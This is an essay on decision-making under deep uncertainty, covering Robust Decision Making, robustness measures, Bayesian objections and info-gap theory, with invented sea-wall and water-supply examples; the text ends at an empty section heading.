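# Decision-making under deep uncertainty, and whether robust and adaptive strategies amount to power-seeking

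## What is deep uncertainty, and why not plan for the best forecast?

Deep uncertainty means that the people making a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the possible futures are or what their own actions would bring about. Planners of flood defences, reservoirs and armed forces often face it, because what they build lasts for decades and the past is a poor guide to the decades ahead. Since the 1990s researchers have developed methods for such cases, known as decision-making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Planners who use these methods look for options that would work acceptably in many futures, rather than the option that is best in one forecast, and they often leave room to change course later. An agent that always chose this way might accumulate reserves and general abilities, which raises the question of whether it would be seeking power.

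### From risk to ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. Under uncertainty, they do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

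In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa added certainty at the top and gave the scheme its best-known form. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), starts from this version. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or meaningless.

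That last category is very broad. A town that can list three possible rates of sea-level rise, but cannot say which is most likely, is better off than a town with no idea what the sea might do. In 2003 the policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues therefore proposed a scale with more levels. Statistical uncertainty is just below certainty. At this level, numbers can describe the uncertainty adequately, as when engineers use a century of tide records to estimate how often a storm will push the sea above a given height. Scenario uncertainty is next, where people can list what might happen but understand the mechanisms too poorly to assign a probability to any of the possibilities. In recognised ignorance, they know they lack even a sound basis for making the list. Total uncertainty is the lowest level, where people are unaware of their own ignorance.

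Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty for people who can give a rough probability but not an exact one, such as "somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent". They also point out that the field has no agreed scale. Still, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker and two other DMDU researchers gives a rough threshold. Uncertainty is deep when people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, or when they know only that they do not know.

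A single problem, such as sea-level rise, can involve several levels of uncertainty. According to *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019), one probability distribution may be adequate for the years around 2050, for which scientists can describe their uncertainty about Antarctic melting, but it is insufficient for the end of the century. A sea wall built today may have to stand in both periods.

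### The definition and the people behind it

Most of the field uses a definition from the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research institution. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to assign to its key variables, or the value of the different outcomes. By this definition, a group can be deeply uncertain even when every expert in it is confident, if the experts are confident of different things.

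*Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) gives a later, shorter definition that leaves out values. Under this definition, uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. The narrower definition is better for comparing decision rules, since people can disagree about values even when everybody knows the odds. Economists have older names for much the same idea. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of models that link climate and the economy, treats deep uncertainty as equivalent to "Knightian uncertainty" and to "ambiguity".

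The term "deep uncertainty" is fairly recent. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (2014), the risk analyst Roger Cooke traced its first documented use to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider's testimony to the US Senate in October 2003, the same year as the RAND report. RAND's analysts had by then spent a decade on the underlying techniques, which involve running a computer model many times under different assumptions. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), the philosopher Casey Helgeson names RAND and Deltares, a Dutch water and subsoil research institute, as core contributors.

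The DMDU Society lists its first annual meeting as November 2013, when the World Bank invited 40 researchers to Washington. The second meeting, at RAND in 2014, led to the decision to form a society, which Mogensen and Thorstad say was established in December 2015. Its members produced the field's first general handbook in 2019.

### A town chooses a sea wall

Suppose a coastal town has to choose among three sea walls. A low wall is cheap, but the sea will come over it if the water rises fast. A high wall is expensive and is worth the money only if the water rises fast. An expandable wall costs more than the low wall at the start because its foundations are broad enough for the town to raise it later, and raising it in a hurry is also expensive. The payoffs below are invented. They include everything the town cares about, including building costs and flood damage, and higher is better.

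| | Slow rise | Middling rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 60 | −50 |
| High wall | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Expandable wall | 80 | 65 | 30 |

If the council planned only for the most likely future, and assumed that was slow rise, it would read only the first column and build the low wall. Planners have made expensive mistakes this way. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Channel Tunnel between England and France. Most of the forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than forecasters had predicted.

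The tunnel is a warning against relying on one forecast, and the standard theory of decision does not rely on one. It tells the council to use every column. The council gives each future a probability, multiplies each payoff by the probability of its future, and adds up the row. The total is the option's expected utility:

expected utility = p(slow) × payoff if slow + p(middling) × payoff if middling + p(fast) × payoff if fast

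With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the low wall scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × (−50) = 73. The high wall scores 45 and the expandable wall 70.5, so the council should build the low one. If the council instead gives all three futures the same probability, the expandable wall scores highest at 58.3, compared with 50 for the high wall and 36.7 for the low wall.

It takes much less than that to change the answer. If slow rise stays twice as likely as middling rise and only the chance of fast rise varies, the low wall is the best choice until that chance reaches about 13 per cent. The expandable wall is best from there to about 51 per cent, and the high wall is best above that. The case for the low wall therefore depends on whether the chance of fast rise is nearer 10 per cent or 15, and few climate scientists would want to defend that distinction for the end of the century.

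### Turning the question round

Lempert and colleagues accept that when the assumptions of expected utility hold, formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision, but they argue that those assumptions fail over fifty or a hundred years. A radical invention or a political upheaval could outweigh everything in the model, and nobody can know how likely one is. Asking experts helps little, because they consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised.

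They add a political difficulty that may matter more in practice. When people with opposed interests share a decision, each side will favour the probabilities that support the policy it already wants. In the town, the hotel owners who want to keep their sea view put the chance of fast rise at 10 per cent, which supports the low wall, while the families in the low-lying streets put it at 20 per cent, which supports the expandable one. Neither side can show that the other is wrong, so the disagreement about which wall to build becomes a disagreement about the probability of fast rise.

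DMDU researchers respond by changing the order of work. In the usual procedure, which they call "predict, then act", analysts ask what future conditions will be, then which decision is best under those conditions, and finally how sensitive that decision is to the forecast. Lempert starts instead from a proposed strategy. Analysts test it against a wide range of futures to find where it fails, then revise it and test it again. They still use the same computer models, but to trace what follows from each set of assumptions.

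Helgeson describes a simplified example of this kind of work, which the hydrologist Casey Brown and colleagues based on the reservoirs that supply the Boston area. They assessed the option of leaving the system as it was, and required a 95 per cent chance of meeting all demand for water in any given year. Brown's team worked backwards from that figure to find the combinations of warming and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would miss that target. On a chart of the two variables, those combinations lay on one side of a sloping line. The analysts needed climate science only after that, for the much easier question of how plausible the conditions on the dry side of the line were.

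Analysts using this method still need some information about probabilities, but they need less of it, and later in the process. Helgeson also notes that once they have divided the futures into "too dry" and "wet enough", a slight shortfall counts the same as a disastrous one, so planners lose some of their ability to tell bad outcomes from terrible ones.

The same exercise would show the council that the low wall is a poor choice in only one of the three futures, but a very poor one in that future. The council would still have to decide which wall to build. Many DMDU researchers recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of futures. Older rules compare options by their worst outcomes or by their largest regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result in a given future and the best result available in that future.

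### The orthodox reply

Defenders of expected utility can answer, first, that their theory already accounts for the value of flexibility. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* describes an example from British government guidance that is similar to the town's. The Treasury compared building a large sea wall now with building one that engineers could upgrade later. It mapped the choices in a decision tree and estimated the expected value of each investment under low and high sea-level rise. The expected value of the upgradeable wall therefore includes the benefit of being able to choose later. The town's table also includes this benefit in the payoffs of the expandable wall, which scores only 2.5 points below the low wall on the first set of odds.

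The second answer is more fundamental. Bayesians hold that people should express their uncertainty as probabilities and always can, because a probability measures a person's degree of belief and doesn't require a long run of similar cases. Cooke explains how to find the number, following work by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. An interviewer offers someone a choice between $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $10,000 if the United States does. The person will choose the team they think is more likely to win. The interviewer then divides all the possibilities into, say, a hundred pieces that the person finds about equally likely. If the person thinks a French win is as likely as twelve of those pieces together, their probability for it is about 12 per cent. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions has exactly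 one set of probabilities, even if they never write it down.

On this view, the council already has odds and is only reluctant to state them. Cooke thinks "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for not quantifying, and that people who appeal to Knight haven't read far enough. He has a point about Knight's text. Knight offered "subjective probability" as another name for what he called uncertainty. He also wrote that for someone facing a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their opinions into rough odds anyway.

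A Bayesian doesn't need exact figures either. Cooke considers experts who will say only that the chance of ice sheets adding more than a metre to sea level by 2100 is between 0.1 and 0.5, and he is unconvinced by the reasons people give for refusing to average over such a range. If the town's chance of a fast rise lay in that range, and the council treated every value in it as equally likely, the average would be 0.3. The expandable wall would then score 61.5, against 48.3 for the high wall and 45.7 for the low one. An orthodox analyst who admitted how little anyone knows could therefore choose the same wall as a DMDU planner.

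DMDU planners may be using probabilities after all. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that a measure of robustness, which in its simplest form counts the futures in which an option does well, may be a probability measure under another name. A council that counted columns in the table would in effect be giving each future a probability of one third. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may be answerable, but anyone who claims to plan without probabilities has to answer it.

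Cooke himself lists several limits to the Bayesian case too. The most serious one here is that degrees of belief belong to individuals. Under certain conditions, people who see the same evidence accumulate will converge on the same probabilities, but without that evidence "differing partial beliefs are unavoidable". The evidence on late-century ice melt will arrive long after the town has poured its concrete. The economic theorist Itzhak Gilboa (2014) goes further in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, arguing that a rational person need not be a Bayesian.

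The dispute is therefore more about how much a poorly supported probability should influence a decision than about whether anyone can produce one. The Bayesian answer is persuasive for a landowner protecting her own field with her own money, because she has to build something and her best guess is better than none. It is less useful to a council, which has no single best guess. If members' estimates of the probability of fast rise range from 10 to 20 per cent, maximising expected utility will favour the low wall on some estimates and the expandable one on others, and it provides no way to choose whose estimate to use.

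## How does Robust Decision Making find a strategy that works in many futures?

The council in the sea-wall example could not choose a wall because its members disagreed about the chance of fast rise. Analysts at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) for disputes like this one. It postpones the argument about chances until the group knows whether it matters. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis "backward". Analysts start with a proposed plan and test it on a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions.

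### Testing a water plan

An RDM study begins with a meeting where the people who share the decision list their goals, the actions open to them and the uncertainties outside their control. Analysts build a model that links the three, or use an existing one. The participants have to agree on the range of values worth testing for each uncertain quantity, but not on what the value will turn out to be.

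The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in a fast-growing part of Southern California, went through this process in 2007. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to meet rising demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. RAND's analysts simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 cases. Each case combined assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and the agency's success in meeting its own targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above its original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

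This does not mean that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts spread the cases across the range of assumptions without saying how likely any of them were. They then describe the failures in a step they call scenario discovery. Each case is a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertain quantity, and a statistical algorithm searches that space for a region that contains most of the failures and few of the successes. One common algorithm starts with all the cases and repeatedly trims a thin slice from an edge, each time choosing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining cases. The analysts have to decide when to stop. If they trim too much, the region will be almost all failures, but it will leave out many other failures and take too many conditions to remember easily.

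For the Inland Empire plan, the search reduced six uncertain quantities to three conditions. Costs were high only when rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain reaching the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

Lempert and colleagues compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive plans, under which the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too wide. Adding these checks to the first steps of the agency's 2005 plan reduced the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. More recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years reduced it to 25. Adopting every early measure on the list would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out. The managers had to judge how much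 effort a few more successes were worth, because the model could not determine this. They chose the plan that failed in 25 cases, and most of its improvement came from the commitment to check the gap and respond.

Analysts can sometimes turn the final trade-off into a question about beliefs. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered insurers against very large terrorist attacks. RAND modelled the cost to taxpayers over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. It found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay for. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption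 about Congress, it would save them money. A legislator who doubted that a future Congress would pay nothing therefore had reason to expect savings, without having to predict how much it would pay. Congress renewed the guarantee, and RAND's own view is that its study contributed significantly to the debate.

### A carbon tax, a subsidy, or both

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early study, used Robust Decision Making (RDM) to compare quite different policies. Lempert still uses this example to demonstrate RDM in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

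The question was whether governments that want to cut greenhouse gas emissions should tax carbon, subsidise low-emission technology, or both. In standard economics, a tax is enough if the market has no other faults, because it makes polluters pay for the harm they cause. Adding a subsidy would then distort the market. But when one firm tries a new energy technology, other firms learn from its experience, and rising production may lower the price for everybody. The first firm receives nothing for these benefits, so too few firms may be willing to go first.

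Robalino and Lempert built a model in which simulated firms choose among high-, medium- and low-emission energy technologies. The firms differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk, and each asks a sample of the others how a new technology has worked for them. The model had more than 40 parameters, many of which were known only to lie within a range, so they used a search algorithm to find combinations of values that fitted what people knew. The model had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no technology could grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years. The search found 1,611 such combinations, across which low-emission technology's share of the market in 2045 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

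They then defined three strategies, with rules for changing course. The first was a tax that started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 per cent a year, but fell back to $100 if the world economy shrank. The second was a subsidy that paid 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended when that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if it still had less than a fifth. The third combined the two.

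Testing every strategy in every possible future would have taken too long and produced results nobody could understand. So Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected the future market share of low-emission technology. They concentrated on four: how fast costs fell as production grew, how much firms learned from one another, how much firms disliked risk, and how much their preferences differed. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth, varied all five across a grid, and held the other parameters at their average values. At each point, they calculated each strategy's regret, measured in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

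The tax alone did best where the four market effects were small, as standard theory predicts. Where those effects were larger, the combination did best and also made output less variable. Robalino and Lempert found no case in which the subsidy alone was a viable response to climate change. They also found that a government should prefer the combination if it thought the probability of the market effects was above roughly a third. People who disagreed about the exact probability could still agree on the policy, as long as all their estimates were above that level.

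Finally, the two researchers searched for counterexamples across the full range of every parameter. Among roughly 5,000 points, they found three more kinds of case where the tax alone did better: when firms learned nothing from one another, when firms learned little and all had the same preferences, and when higher energy prices did not slow growth. At some other points, random variation was too large to tell the strategies apart.

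These checks tested the model's parameters more thoroughly than its structure, and searching the parameters of a single model cannot show whether it is the right model. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert made climate damage depend on current emissions instead of the accumulated stock of carbon dioxide, and the results were less favourable to the combination. They also thought it almost certain that real firms do not learn from random samples of other firms.

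### Three measures of robustness

The Inland Empire agency counted failures against a fixed target, while Robalino and Lempert looked for low regret. The first measure can be written as the share of futures in which an option reaches the target. A third common measure is the worst case, the option's lowest payoff in any future.

The best option can depend on the measure used and on the threshold set for it. The table below shows the number of futures, out of three, in which each sea wall meets each of four standards.

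| | Payoff of at least 30 | Payoff of at least 35 | Payoff of at least 65 | Regret of at most 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High wall | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Expandable wall | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the council requires a payoff of at least 30, the high and expandable walls both pass in all three futures. If it requires 35, the expandable wall fails under fast rise, and only the high wall passes everywhere. If it requires 65, the high wall fails in every future, and the council would favour the expandable wall. The high wall is better by the worst-case measure, since its lowest payoff is 40, but the expandable wall is better by the regret standard.

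McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by breaking each measure into three choices. Analysts decide whether to use payoffs, regrets, or a simple pass or fail. They also decide which futures to include, such as all of them or only the worst, and how to combine the results, for example by taking the average or the spread. The choice of futures reflects an attitude to risk, since looking only at the worst future is more cautious than averaging over all of them. McPhail and colleagues tested their account on the water supply of Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an invented river based on part of the Rhine.

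Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. According to McPhail and colleagues' review, a 2007 study by Lempert and Myles Collins found that expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based version of RDM led to similar choices. A 2015 study by Jonathan Herman and colleagues found that the choice of measure could significantly change which option ranked first, although its two regret measures tended to agree.

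The definition of robustness can affect how well a system performs as well as how strategies rank. At Lake Como, the operator has to balance flood control against water for irrigation. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, simulated the operator's decisions in a changing climate under several definitions of robustness, and the system's performance varied considerably. When they gave the simulated operator the wrong attitude to risk, they generally underestimated how well the system would perform. They recommend treating the definition of robustness as another uncertainty in the study. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five robustness measures on a policy for Europe's energy transition and recommends using several, with average performance and the spread around it scored separately.

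Which futures planners sample may matter less than how they measure robustness. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) examines this with the "lake problem", a standard test case in which a town must decide how much pollution to release into a lake. Different sets of scenarios changed the options' robustness scores but had relatively little effect on their ranking. This is only one test problem, which is not enough to generalise from.

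### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

Mogensen and Thorstad look for the intuition behind robustness. A policy that is best under a planner's best guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out, so relying on the guess alone seems unwise. Choosing by the most pessimistic set of probabilities also seems unwise, because the decision then depends on one extreme view. The natural alternative is to count how many of the permitted sets of probabilities support an option, but this again raises the concern that robustness is really a probability measure.

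The history of the idea supports this worry. Proponents of RDM have drawn on the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Starr considered every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures, gave each assignment the same weight, and chose the option that had the highest expected utility under the most assignments. He said explicitly that this involved a probability distribution over probability distributions. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged that their robustness measure was equivalent to treating all possibilities as equally likely and scoring each outcome as 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

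Savage pointed out that probabilities of probabilities reduce to ordinary probabilities. Suppose the council is 50 per cent confident that the chance of fast rise is 10 per cent, and 50 per cent confident that it is 20 per cent. Its overall chance of fast rise is then 15 per cent, which is the single figure the council said it could not give. If slow rise is still twice as likely as middling rise, that figure is enough to favour the expandable wall.

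Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners who count probability distributions instead of futures can deny that they are assigning probabilities to what they count. On one view of evidence, even an ideal reasoner should sometimes hold a range of probabilities, with no single correct distribution within it. A probability measure applies only to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, so on this view counting the distributions that favour an option does not assign probabilities to them. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. DMDU researchers often write that the probabilities are "unknown", which implies that a correct set exists. The argument also does not apply to planners who count futures, which is the more common practice, because exactly one future will happen.

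The objection therefore succeeds against a bare count of futures. In the sea-wall table, if the council divided fast rise into "fast" and "very fast", the low wall's share of passes at a threshold of 30 would fall from two thirds to a half, although nobody had learned anything about the sea. The objection is weaker when one option passes in every future where its rival passes, and in others too. The high wall does so against the low wall at a threshold of 30, so no set of weights could put the low wall ahead on passes. The objection also does not apply to a study like the one on terrorism insurance, which shows which beliefs favour which decision and leaves readers to supply the beliefs.

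### Why settle for good enough?

Even if counting cases is legitimate, planners could count the cases in which an option is the best, as Starr did, instead of those in which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad find no logical connection between robustness and satisficing, so robust satisficing needs a separate defence. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean searching through options one at a time and taking the first that meets one's standards. This saves effort, but saving effort cannot justify satisficing in RDM, where planners compare options they already have.

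Mogensen and Thorstad find a better defence of robust satisficing in voting theory. They treat each probability distribution consistent with the evidence as a voter. Under Starr's rule, every voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable.

Approval voting helps when two options are similar. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. Now suppose that the ballot includes two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy, and its supporters divide equally between them. If each voter names only a favourite, the tax alone wins with 40 per cent against 30 and 30, although its support has not grown. Under approval voting, most supporters of one combination would also approve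 the other, and the tax alone would still lose. Vote-splitting is a particular problem for planners because they can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

The argument counts against the way RDM analysts usually define "good enough". Approval voting avoids the problem only if each voter's standard stays the same when the list of options changes, but regret is measured against the best option on the list. Suppose the council accepts a regret of up to 30, so that only the expandable wall passes in all three futures. Someone then proposes building nothing, which the council has no intention of doing, with payoffs of 115 under slow rise, 20 under middling rise and −150 under fast rise. The proposal raises the best payoff under slow rise from 100 to 115, so the expandable wall's regret in that future rises from 20 to 35. It now passes in only two futures, and all three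 walls tie. With a fixed payoff threshold of 30, their scores would not have changed.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe, yet if the planet became uninhabitable whatever people did, their regret could be zero. RAND's 2003 report defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Officials understandably want this, but it matters less to the people who live behind the wall.

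A fixed threshold has its own weakness, because somebody has to set it. In the town, whether the expandable wall is acceptable in every future depends on whether the threshold is 30 or 35. This is a minor problem if the law or an engineering standard already supplies the number. Otherwise, planners may end up arguing about the threshold instead of about probabilities. The rule also cannot choose between the high wall and the expandable one when the threshold is 30. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners could use robust satisficing as a first test, then use other criteria to choose among the options that pass. They also concede that they have compared approval voting with only one rival. Other voting methods need no threshold, and one of those might be better still.

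### RDM as a heuristic for institutions

In his 2025 account, Lempert claims less for RDM than these critics assume. He presents it as a set of concepts, processes and tools for examining many scenarios and several objectives, meant "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". He says much of its value lies in helping people with different expectations learn from the analysis and agree. A council could use RDM this way without accepting robust satisficing as the correct rule for choosing.

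Thorstad defends DMDU methods on similar lines in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. He argues that they are heuristics, meaning practical procedures that leave out some information to reach good decisions with reasonable effort. An analyst who samples futures and scores them as pass or fail is using such a procedure. Thorstad also thinks these methods suit institutions, which often decide collectively, face high stakes, and have the resources for modelling that most individuals couldn't do.

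This lets him answer people who ask why planners do not just maximise expected utility. The standard for judging whether an act was right need not be the procedure people use to decide. Someone who acts out of love for their family may do more good than someone who calculates the expected utility of every kindness. Similarly, an institution might come closer to maximising expected utility by using RDM than by trying to calculate it. Under deep uncertainty, a full probabilistic model can be very expensive, and many reputable consultants will refuse to build one. Those who do build one may overfit it to sparse data and get worse forecasts than a simpler method would give.

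Critics also object that the choice rules in these methods are decades old. Thorstad replies that most of what is new comes before the choice, in how to build the model, which futures to examine, how to invent better options and when to stop. The Inland Empire study supports this, since the agency gained most from an adaptive plan that was not among its original options.

Thorstad concedes much to the orthodox theory in his defence, because he allows that expected utility can remain the standard by which people judge a decision. His defence also makes the value of RDM largely an empirical question, and there is little evidence to answer it. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, these are recent tools for decisions with consequences over very long periods, so nobody has yet seen how those decisions turn out. Researchers can still compare methods inside a model. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared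 three many-objective methods on the lake problem and found that those giving more weight to robustness during the search produced more robust strategies. This finding is useful to an analyst who has already decided to look for robust strategies, but it cannot show whether a water agency that adopts them will do better than one that maximises expected utility.

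## What does info-gap theory measure, and is it worst-case reasoning?

Analysts using Robust Decision Making have to choose a range of futures to test, and a plan's score can change with the range. Planners using info-gap theory start from a single best estimate. They ask how wrong the estimate can be before a plan stops meeting its requirement, and they prefer the plan that tolerates the largest error. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory from his work on the reliability of mechanical structures. His web page *Info-gap Theory of Decision* lists later applications in conservation, medicine, finance and homeland security.

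### How wrong can the estimate be?

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, builds every decision model from three components. The system model gives the result of each decision for any value of the uncertain quantities. The performance requirement is the lowest acceptable result. The uncertainty model consists of a best estimate surrounded by a family of nested sets of possible values. Each set contains every value within a certain distance of the estimate, called the horizon of uncertainty. At a horizon of zero, the set contains only the estimate, and it expands as the horizon grows. The planner does not know the true value, or how large the horizon must be for the set to include it.

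The robustness of a decision is the largest horizon at which even the worst outcome meets the requirement:

robustness = the largest h for which the lowest R(q, u), over all u in U(h), is at least r

q is the decision, u is the uncertain quantity, U(h) is the set of values within horizon h, R(q, u) is the result, and r is the requirement. To calculate robustness, the planner finds the worst result within a small horizon, then widens the horizon until the worst result just meets the requirement. If a decision would miss the requirement even when the estimate is correct, its robustness is zero.

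Ben-Haim's introductory example is a beam that rests on a support at each end. Engineers have an estimate of the load on each metre, but the real load may differ from it anywhere along the beam. The beam fails if the bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, goes above a critical value. If the estimated load is even, the worst case within any horizon is a load that is too heavy by the full amount everywhere. This gives:

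robustness = 8 × critical bending moment ÷ length² − estimated load

The first part of the formula is the even load that would bring the beam to its limit, so robustness here is spare capacity. A shorter or stronger beam has more. Ben-Haim also shows that robustness can rise substantially if engineers can rule out some patterns of load, even though the beam has not changed. Robustness therefore depends on what the engineers know as well as what they build.

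Errors can also be favourable. Ben-Haim's second function, opportuneness, is the smallest horizon at which a windfall becomes possible, where a windfall is a result w that is much better than the requirement:

opportuneness = the smallest h for which the highest R(q, u), over all u in U(h), is at least w

A low opportuneness value is better, because it means that a small favorable error would be enough to bring the windfall. Robustness guarantees the required result for every error within the horizon, while opportuneness means only that some error within the horizon would bring the windfall.

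### A reservoir or wells

Suppose a town needs a new water supply and its planners expect 900 millimetres of rain a year. All the figures in this example are invented. Plan A is a reservoir that would supply 100 million litres a day if the forecast is right, and 40 million less for every 100 millimetres by which rainfall falls short. Plan B is a set of wells that would supply 80 million litres and lose only 10 million for each 100 millimetres. In wetter years, both plans gain at the same rates. If one unit of error is 100 millimetres of rain, the formula becomes:

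robustness = (estimated supply − required supply) ÷ loss per unit of error

| Required supply (million litres a day) | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2 |
| 73.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 78 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The choice depends on how much water the town needs. At 60 million litres, the wells are better because they can tolerate a shortfall of 200 millimetres, while the reservoir can tolerate only 100. At 78 million, the reservoir is better. The two plans are equally robust at about 73.3 million.

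Robustness always falls as the requirement rises, which Ben-Haim says people sometimes call the "pessimist's theorem". The rate at which it falls determines how much the town must lower its requirement to become more robust. Each extra unit of robustness requires giving up 10 million litres with the wells and 40 million with the reservoir.

Ben-Haim's case against choosing the plan with the best estimated result rests on the bottom row. The reservoir is estimated to supply 100 million litres, but its robustness at that level is zero, since any shortfall in rain would bring the supply below 100. A council that chose the reservoir for its estimate would be relying on a figure with no margin for error. In *What Makes A Good Decision*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) make the case more general. They argue that trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive when people cannot meaningfully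 specify probabilities, and they propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice instead.

The reservoir scores better on opportuneness, because it needs 50 millimetres more rain than forecast to produce a windfall of 120 million litres, while the wells need 400 millimetres more. A council that requires 60 million litres therefore has to weigh the safety of the wells against the reservoir's better chance of a surplus. If the council requires 78 million, the reservoir is better on both measures.

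Somebody still has to set the requirement, as with the pass marks in Robust Decision Making. But info-gap planners can show the council a curve of robustness for every possible requirement. Members who disagree about how much water the town needs could still agree on the wells if all their figures are below 73.3 million.

### Is info-gap maximin in another form?

Ben-Haim has described info-gap theory as radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, disputes this. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proves that the general info-gap model is a case of maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

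In the proof, the planner chooses a plan and a horizon together. Each pair scores the size of its horizon if the plan meets the requirement everywhere within that horizon, and zero otherwise. Suppose the town needs 60 million litres. The wells with a horizon of 2 score 2. The wells with a horizon of 2.1 score zero, because a shortfall of 210 millimetres would reduce the supply to 59 million. The reservoir's best score is 1. Maximin selects the pair with the highest worst-case score, the wells with a horizon of 2, and info-gap planners would reach the same answer.

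According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap model has no worst case, so the theory cannot be maximin. He is right that the horizon has no fixed limit, and this matters in practice. To apply maximin directly to the two plans, the council would first have to say how dry a year could be. If it could not rule out a year with no rain, both plans would supply nothing at worst, and maximin could not choose between them. Info-gap planners do not have to set such a limit, but the proof requires only that they look for the worst outcome within each horizon, which they do.

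*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, a 2011 comparison of three decision methods, supports Sniedovich on the mathematics. It contains a proof that, under fairly mild conditions, the info-gap solution is the same as the "Γ-minimax" solution for a particular horizon. Γ-minimax is a worst-case rule for people who have a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. They choose the option whose highest expected loss across those distributions is smallest.

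Info-gap and maximin planners read the same graph in different directions. A maximin planner chooses a horizon and reads off the guaranteed supply, while an info-gap planner chooses a supply and reads off the horizon. They may still build different things. At a shortfall of 100 millimetres, the reservoir guarantees 60 million litres and the wells 70 million, so a maximin planner who fixed the horizon there would choose the wells. An info-gap planner who needed 78 million litres would choose the reservoir.

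Info-gap is therefore worst-case reasoning, and the claim that it is radically new is wrong. It may still be useful, since a town can probably say how much water it needs more easily than how dry the worst year will be. Sniedovich's more serious complaint is about where info-gap planners look for the worst case. He does not object to maximin itself, which he says researchers in robust optimisation use properly.

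### Searching around a poor estimate

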